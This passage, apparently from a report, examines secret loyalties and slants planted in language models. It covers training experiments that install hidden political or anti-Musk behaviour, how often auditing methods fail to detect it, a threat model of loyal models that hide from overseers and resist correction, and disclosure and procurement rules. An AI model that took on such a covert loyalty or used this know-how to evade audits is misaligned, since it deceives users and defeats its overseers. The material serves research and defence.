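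The training worked about equally well at all three sizes, and the loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to produce it. Selectivity, the share of non-target cases in which the behaviour does not appear, was 97.5% to 98.5% when the politician was the intended one but the user's views weren't extreme in that way. It was 99% to 100% when the views were extreme but benefited a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the models' predictions moved by less than 0.005 on the divergence measure used earlier, which is about half the divergence produced by the change from 90% to 85% in the tea recipe example.

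The researchers then acted as auditors with five levels of knowledge, ranging from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the kind of conversation that brought out the loyalty. At every level they tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. These included asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its reply.

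None of the five techniques detected anything until the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew which kind of conversation to look for. When the auditor knew the name, the highest detection rate was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions, and many combinations of technique and model still detected nothing. Each rate comes from 30 answers, so 17% means 5 answers, and a single 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The repeated zeros across models and techniques are stronger evidence than any single zero.

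An automated auditor called Petri, which holds conversations with a model and adapts as it goes, did little better. Its scores mostly did not distinguish the trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, the raw counts were misleading. By hand count, the trained models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

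A matched comparison helped. When the researchers ran the static tests with full information and swapped in four other politicians, the 7-billion-weight model produced loyal answers 18% of the time for the real target and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. In principle, an auditor could repeat this for every plausible politician and condition, but testing 1,000 politicians under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations.

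This loyalty was far narrower than an ordinary slant. A slant against the kettle maker Orvane appears when a shopper asks about kettles, and an auditor can find it by comparing the tone of ordinary answers. None of these tests was designed to do that, so the 0% doesn't mean that auditors would miss such a slant. It does show that asking a model about its hidden aims is a poor substitute for observing it in the situation where those aims matter.

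### Checking the training data

Inspecting the training data worked better than static questioning of the trained models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was planted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from the planted set, compared with 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These counts are very small, but even one planted conversation is a reason to read more of the data. Static questioning of models trained on the same mixtures had a detection rate of at most 3%, and only when the auditor knew which politician was involved.

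The method works only if the sample includes a planted example. When 3.125% of the data is planted, a sample of 100 contains at least one planted example 96% of the time. When 0.1% is planted, which was enough to slant Alpaca against Joe Biden, the figure falls to 10%, and the auditor would have to read about 3,000 examples to raise it to 95%. The planted conversations were also unusually easy to recognize because they encouraged violence and sabotage, whereas favourable answers about a kettle would not alarm anyone. Banerjee and Aarne note in *AI Integrity* (2026) that filtering can fail even when the judging model has exact details of how the attack works. Outsiders also rarely have access to the data.

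### A slant against one named person

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 altered models to test what an auditor can find with the weights but without the training data or an unaltered copy. One group of models comes close to the slants discussed here. The researchers trained them to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up and neutral about other subjects. In the most successful version at each size, the share of answers about him that were negative was:

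| Model | Weights | Negative answers about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 95% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 63% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% |

For comparison, the researchers report 0% to 3% on questions that don't mention Musk. That is weak evidence that the slant is selective, because the judge counted only negativity directed at Musk, and answers on other subjects seldom discuss him. It would have been more informative to report the share of negative answers about Musk before training, or about similar businesspeople afterwards.

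The benchmark's simplest search method tries to find the hidden cue that triggers a behaviour. It adds each of about 24,000 text fragments to a set of test questions and ranks the fragments by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The planted cue ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The method suits planted code words, but the models trained against Musk had none, since their cue was the subject of the conversation. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, undetectable by such a search or by anyone who doesn't already suspect the target.

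The slant is hard to find by searching for a strange word, but an auditor who doesn't suspect Musk in particular can find it fairly easily by asking ordinary questions about a long list of people. If answers about comparable people are negative 10% of the time, even the weakest of these slants, at 55% negative, would stand out among 10,000 names after about 50 answers about each, or half a million in total.

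An auditor may also detect a slant toward one name by testing related names. In another part of the benchmark, one model had learned a different behaviour tied to Joe Biden's name, and it often behaved the same way when Donald Trump or Barack Obama appeared instead. Lamerton and Roger's models show that training can remove most of this spread, so an auditor can't rely on related names to reveal a slant.

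### Comparing a model's insides before and after

Someone with both the old and the new weights can look for the change directly. One way is to give both versions the same questions about many names and measure how far their predictions differ for each name:

$$D(e)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid q_e)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid q_e)\big)$$

Here $q_e$ is question $q$ with the name $e$ in it, and $D$ on the right is the same divergence as before. If a developer changed only the model's sentiment toward Orvane, $D(\text{Orvane})$ should be much larger than the values for other kettle makers. The auditor can calculate these values without a judging model, but she must read some answers to learn whether the change was praise, criticism or a corrected address. She must also calculate a separate value for each name, because an average over ordinary conversations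 could be as small as it was for Lamerton and Roger's models.

Comparing the old and new weights can also show how someone made the change. If a developer merged a low-rank add-on of rank 8 into a 4,096 by 4,096 table, subtracting the old table from the new one leaves a difference in which every row is, apart from rounding, a mixture of the same eight patterns. This is strong evidence of low-rank training, but many businesses use low-rank training for honest reasons. The comparison also works poorly on a normal product update, because further training has changed every table and the answers about every name.

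It is harder to tell the purpose of a change from a model's internal activity. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. Another model then investigated them, and with only an ordinary chat interface it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect or alter the target's activations did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, trained on documents describing the behaviour, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on examples of the behaviour, which is probably closer to how someone would train a slant, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%).

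The training method therefore affects how easily auditors can detect a slant. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who recovered traces of the training material from some document-trained models with simple tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping, because the investigator underused the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or didn't draw the right conclusion. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a current model might make better use of the same tools.

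Hughes and colleagues tried an internal measure that doesn't need the old weights. For each input, they calculated how strongly small changes in the text affect the weights' influence on a behaviour, a quantity they call $\sigma_1$. They then compared its value with and without a candidate cue $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}$$

Planted cues tended to produce a low ratio, while most other fragments that brought out the behaviour did not. The measure is useful for sorting suspected cues, but the auditor has to supply them. The published comparison averages over several kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well the measure works on a slant against a person.

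A cruder signal came from TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Models that the team had trained toward negative sentiment, in general or about Musk, scored up to 10% higher than matched models trained without the planted examples. Scores on three other general tests changed much less. Perhaps a model trained to be negative also rejects more false claims, in which case training a model to praise Orvane might have the opposite effect or none. To see the shift, an auditor needs a matched model for comparison, which outsiders usually don't have.

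Sentiment also doesn't seem to sit in one place where an inspector could find and remove it. In models trained to turn negative after a planted cue, removing half of certain components cut the share of negative answers from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered a general knowledge score from 0.58 to about 0.44. The team also found that someone who penalizes changes to unrelated answers during training can still install such a behaviour in some smaller models, which leaves fewer differences to find when comparing the model before and after training.

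### Whether broad bias is easy to find

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that a broad ideological bias is the least worrying kind of tampering because evaluators can find it by prompting a model repeatedly on sensitive topics. Because the bias is always present, evaluators don't need to find a trigger phrase, as they would for a behaviour that appears only in response to one. They think the main shortage is of institutions with the staff and money to run the tests.

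AuditBench partly supports them. Some of its models flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary answers, and the investigator found these behaviours reliably just by chatting. It also identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The scoring was generous, because only one of the investigator's ten guesses had to be right. The audits of Chinese models described earlier also found refusals by asking repeated questions, without access to the weights.

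The argument applies less well to brands. A slant toward Orvane, a small kettle maker, is broad in that any question about the company may reveal it, but Orvane is one name among many thousands. Evaluators know to ask about Taiwan and abortion, whereas no list of sensitive topics includes a small kettle maker. The auditor therefore has to screen a long list of names, and won't check a company that is missing from it.

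It is also easier to find a difference than to agree that it is a bias, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that official assessments could become political. They add that detection would be much harder if models learned to hide their aims from evaluators.

A slant can also be profitable while being too small to notice easily. In the earlier example, a slant that raised the share of shoppers who buy from Orvane from 5% to 6% was worth $100,000 a month. Suppose it did this by raising the share of answers that recommend Orvane by the same amount. To detect the change, an auditor who already suspected Orvane would need about 8,200 answers about its kettles and as many about a matched company's. An auditor screening 10,000 names would need about 30,400 for each. The developer could probably find the same change with far fewer questions, because it has the previous version of the model and can read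 the probability of a recommendation directly instead of counting answers.

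## Whether a developer may choose whom its model favours

A developer can find a slant in its own model more easily than an outsider can, and must then decide what to do about it. The developer may discover that its assistant accidentally favours Orvane, or Orvane may ask to be favoured. Whether the developer may allow this favouritism depends partly on what an assistant is supposed to be.

### Newspaper, agent or purchase

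One view is that a developer is like a newspaper publisher. A newspaper may back a party, choose its front page and print its owner's opinions, and readers who dislike it can buy another. Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral position exists, which supports this view because a developer can't have a duty to do the impossible. On this view, people need to know each model's viewpoint and have several models to choose from.

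Disclosure best justifies a model's bias on questions of value. A religious school could offer an assistant that answers moral questions from the school's tradition, and pupils who knew this would have little to complain about. Disclosure works badly for a bias about Orvane's kettles, because whether their lids crack is a question of fact.

Readers can also judge a newspaper more easily than an assistant. Everyone who buys the same issue gets the same text, but an assistant answers each user privately and may answer differently the next time. A slant in a model's weights also carries over to products that other businesses build on the model and sell under different names. Switching assistants may not help, since Parikh found that models from every major laboratory favoured many of the same brands. The comparison with newspapers doesn't defend a hidden slant, because a newspaper that secretly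 took Orvane's money for a good review would be cheating its readers.

On a second view, an assistant is the user's agent, like a lawyer or a buyer acting for a client. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training models to protect the interests of the person they represent when the other side could exploit what the models reveal. (It calls that person the principal, whereas the principal in a secret loyalty is someone the user doesn't know about.) The paper treats revealing the client's private information as a harm in itself, because nobody can undo it. If an agent tells a seller that its client would pay $80 for a kettle, the client has lost her bargaining position whatever happens next.

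Someone who holds the agent view can compare hidden favour to a lawyer secretly working for the other side, who wrongs her client even if the client wins. On this view, an assistant that secretly favours or disfavours Orvane wrongs the user even if the kettle it recommends is good. Someone who takes this view doesn't need to find a neutral baseline, only to establish whether someone else's interests counted without the user's knowledge.

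It is hard to decide whose agent the assistant is. Shoppers expect an assistant on a retailer's website to work for the retailer, but they may expect a general assistant they pay for to work only for them. The booking assistant in Wu and colleagues' flight tests served both the site and the customer. A strict version of the agent view would forbid this, while a milder and more practical version would require the site to say whom the assistant serves. Neither version easily covers accidental slants, because a developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, though it could have a duty to check for them.

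A third view is that a government, like any customer, may require the models it buys to be neutral without dictating what developers sell to others. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) justifies the order as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

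The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. This exception for judgments the user knows about brings the rule close to the agent view. A hidden preference for one party's candidates would break the rule, but one for Orvane probably wouldn't, because praising a kettle isn't an ideological judgment. The truth-seeking principle still requires truthful answers to factual questions.

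One objection is that the government, as a customer, has political interests of its own. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that "ideological" means different things to different people and could become a label for content that officials dislike, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The neutrality rule might then lead a supplier that fears losing a contract to train its model to favour the government.

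### What counts as a secret loyalty

All three views can allow some favour that the user knows about, but deliberate, hidden favour is harder to defend. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, or principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally.

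Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen in advance to a model that continually judges for itself when to act. Action breadth runs from one fixed response to whatever the model thinks would help the principal. Three cases, assuming that someone installed each deliberately and in secret, might fall as follows:

| Case | How widely it activates | How wide its actions are |
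|---|---|---|
| A mild slant toward Orvane | Narrow: questions about kettles | Narrow: a warmer tone or a higher place on a list |
| A hidden slant toward a political party | Wider: candidates, taxes, crime, schools | Fairly narrow: emphasis, omissions, choice of sources |
| An agent secretly working for a principal | Widest: any task that offers an opportunity | Widest: purchases, messages or changes to code, as it sees fit |

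A model can praise Orvane's kettles without working out what Orvane wants, but a model acting as a secret agent has to know its principal's interests, recognize opportunities and decide when acting is worth the risk of discovery. Experiments on brand slants are therefore weak evidence about such agents. A model's tools also matter, because an assistant with even a mild slant can spend a shopper's money on the favoured brand if it is allowed to place orders.

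An openly partisan chatbot's loyalty isn't secret, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties. But a chatbot labelled conservative could also be trained to favour one conservative candidate over her party rivals, which the label wouldn't disclose.

If a secret loyalty must be intentional, a slant that the developer never noticed isn't one, even though Orvane benefits from it as much as it would from a deliberate slant. A developer that finds the slant, likes the result and keeps it is a harder case, because it intentionally left users uninformed but didn't intentionally cause the slant. Its conduct would be more clearly wrong under the agent view than under the definition.

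Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions show how much depends on intention. Kwon and colleagues evidently mean Grok when they cite a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. If xAI's explanation is true, nobody trained the model to do this, so the case fails the condition in Forethought's summary. It was also less concealed than most, because users could see the searches. The earlier instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump fits the definition better, since someone wrote it deliberately and users weren't told. xAI says an employee added it without approval, but the definition doesn't require the principal to know about the loyalty.

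### How serious the threat is

The fullest argument that secret loyalties are dangerous but manageable is in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It needs four premises:

1. Someone can train a model to serve a principal in the intended way.
2. The model can hide this from its developer and other overseers.
3. The model has the ability and access to do serious harm on the principal's behalf.
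4. Defenders have advantages here that they lack against models that develop harmful aims by accident.

The post bases its premise about training on the experiments by Lamerton and Roger and by Draganov and colleagues, and reads both as showing loyalties that didn't affect other behaviour. That reading is a little generous, since Draganov and colleagues' model sometimes named related faiths instead of Catholicism, and Lamerton and Roger needed counterexamples to stop their models from acting for the wrong politicians. Still, the loyalties mostly worked as intended.

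A loyalty installed midway through training must also survive the rest of training. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, further training on clean articles removed most of a summarizer's slant. According to the post, attackers will probably either install the loyalty late in training or make the model resist later correction. A late installation may still not last, because developers keep training models after releasing them.

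The premise about hiding is the least certain. A developer can monitor an AI system's written reasoning and close off its private channels, whereas a human spy can plan silently and pass notes. In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggested that audits of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. A few months later, Lamerton and Roger found that such audits couldn't tell models with a narrow loyalty from ordinary ones when auditors knew only what they realistically would. Both may be right about different loyalties, because a loyalty that is always active gives an auditor more chances to see it.

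The post lists three abilities, any one of which might be enough for serious harm: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling physical systems. Its main concern is AI research, because a loyal model that trains its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Forethought says the danger begins when AI systems match human experts at AI research, and recommends preparing before then because defences take time to develop.

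By this standard, simple slants are the least dangerous kind of loyalty, because a model can't seize power by overpraising a product. The post rates loyalties that activate in many situations or allow many kinds of action as the most concerning. Brand experiments are therefore poor evidence of a coming coup, but simple slants still matter because they can shift many purchases or votes without any of the three abilities.

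### Whether defenders have the advantage

The post gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model develops aims that nobody wanted.

Defenders can copy an attacker's method to install a loyalty themselves, then study the traces it leaves. The post calls this a weak claim, since it means only that useful traces may exist. Defenders can also monitor what people ask AI research systems to do, because an attacker would probably have to instruct one to help. But the attackers of most concern in the post include senior executives, who may be able to bypass that monitoring.

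Models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so they can check one another's work. This protection fails if one attacker reaches every leading company or if one company pulls far ahead of the rest, which is more likely than not, according to the post. It is also weaker against slants that come from shared training text, which may be the source of the brand preferences Parikh found.

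Catching an attacker who is an employee can prevent a second attempt, because the company can dismiss them and lock them out. It can't do that to a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the likely consequence for an insider, and diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions for a state. A state may decide that an attack is worth those consequences.

The last reason is that defenders can list the plausible principals. The post estimates about 25 high-priority ones among senior officials and AI company leaders, and another 500 to 2,000 if employees with access to training systems are included. If an auditor again tests each principal in 100 situations, with 20 conversations per situation, 25 principals need 50,000 conversations and 2,000 need 4 million. An automated auditor could run that many. Choosing the 100 situations is harder, because the test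 will miss the loyalty if none of them activates it.

The estimate also leaves out people who want sales rather than power. Thousands of brands advertise on ChatGPT, and a list of 25 potential coup leaders would include none of them. Testing for a slant toward one brand takes less work, since ordinary shopping questions would reveal it, but there are far more brands to test. The argument that principals are few is therefore convincing for political takeover but weak for hidden advertising.

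### What developers promise

A developer can publish its rules in a model spec. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes a model spec as a document that sets out a model's intended behaviour, including its rules, defaults and ways of handling conflicts between goals. Publishing a rule that the model should favour its maker would make that loyalty open. Users could hold the developer to a published rule against such favouritism, but the rule wouldn't show that the trained model follows it.

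OpenAI's promise not to sell ChatGPT's answers is a rule of this kind about third parties. It rules out Orvane paying for favourable answers, but not ChatGPT favouring OpenAI's own products, because that involves no payment. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish tests of political even-handedness, but a model could pass those and still favour a kettle maker or its own developer.

### What governments require

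The US neutrality rules apply to purchases by the federal government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo dated 11 December 2025, explains how agencies should apply Trump's order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending. The memo covers new contracts for language models, and existing ones where practicable. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

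Agencies must ask suppliers for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. A supplier could provide all four without mentioning that it had trained the model to favour Orvane. Agencies may also ask for more, including system prompts, the methods and results of bias tests, and changes made to comply with another government's rules. Vought tells them not to demand the weights if they can practicably avoid it. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

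Agencies have since written their own instructions. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the principles to its contracting officers on 8 May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a contract clause in March and revised it in June. The March draft required commercial efforts to ensure compliance, but the June draft required contractors to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft also named fine-tuning and the selection of training data as ways of introducing ideological content, so it would have explicitly covered a political slant in the weights. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia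 were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft.

The final version is looser. GSA released it for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, FedScoop reports, and the list of principles is gone. But GSA can still request documents and testing methods tied to the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data.

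The Pentagon took a stricter approach that month. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported a memo to the officials who manage its purchases. The memo states that compliance is mandatory and supplies standard contract language, including a requirement that contractors answer a written notice of a suspect output within 15 business days, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of each purchase.

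China's rules go further because they apply to services offered to the public and require "core socialist values" rather than neutrality. A developer that trained a model to meet them might have to disclose this to a US agency that asked. The European rules on paid rankings and accurate personal data, described earlier, don't forbid a viewpoint. A consistently unflattering tone about a named person might not break the accuracy rule, though a false statement that he committed murder could.

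### What a checkable disclosure would contain

If a developer announced that its model "may reflect commercial partnerships", nobody could test the statement. A useful disclosure of a slant toward Orvane would need to give:

- the name favoured, the direction of the change, who asked for it and whether they paid
- the versions affected, including compressed copies, each with a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does
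- the training stage and the data used, in a record that nobody can alter afterwards
- the questions, matched companies and scoring method, with results before and after
- effects on related names and in other languages, and any change in refusals
- access to both versions for an independent auditor

For the invented Orvane edit, the developer would report the effect of 0.33 and the scores behind it. An auditor could then ask both versions the same questions and check whether she got about the same figure. She would also add her own questions, because a developer might choose ones that make the slant look small.

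The fingerprint matters because an accurate report on one file is no use to customers who receive a different one, as happened with Perplexity's compressed model. Forethought likewise recommends preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model's weights or prompt, auditing the trained model, and keeping tamper-proof records of training data. In January 2026, it suspected that leading developers were doing only the second of these.

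No disclosure can prove that a model has no slant. A developer could make a narrower claim, for example that it tested 10,000 named companies and found no unexplained difference of more than 10 percentage points in the share of negative answers. An auditor could check this claim on a random sample of the names, but the model could still have smaller slants, or slants about names the developer didn't test.

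Users also need the information where they will see it. A shopper is unlikely to read a technical report before asking about kettles, and many people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could not name the promoted books even when "Sponsored" labels were shown. A short notice beside the answer could say that the developer trained the assistant to speak well of Orvane, with a link to the full results. A shop that built its own assistant on the model would have to repeat the notice, since its customers might never learn which developer's model they were using.
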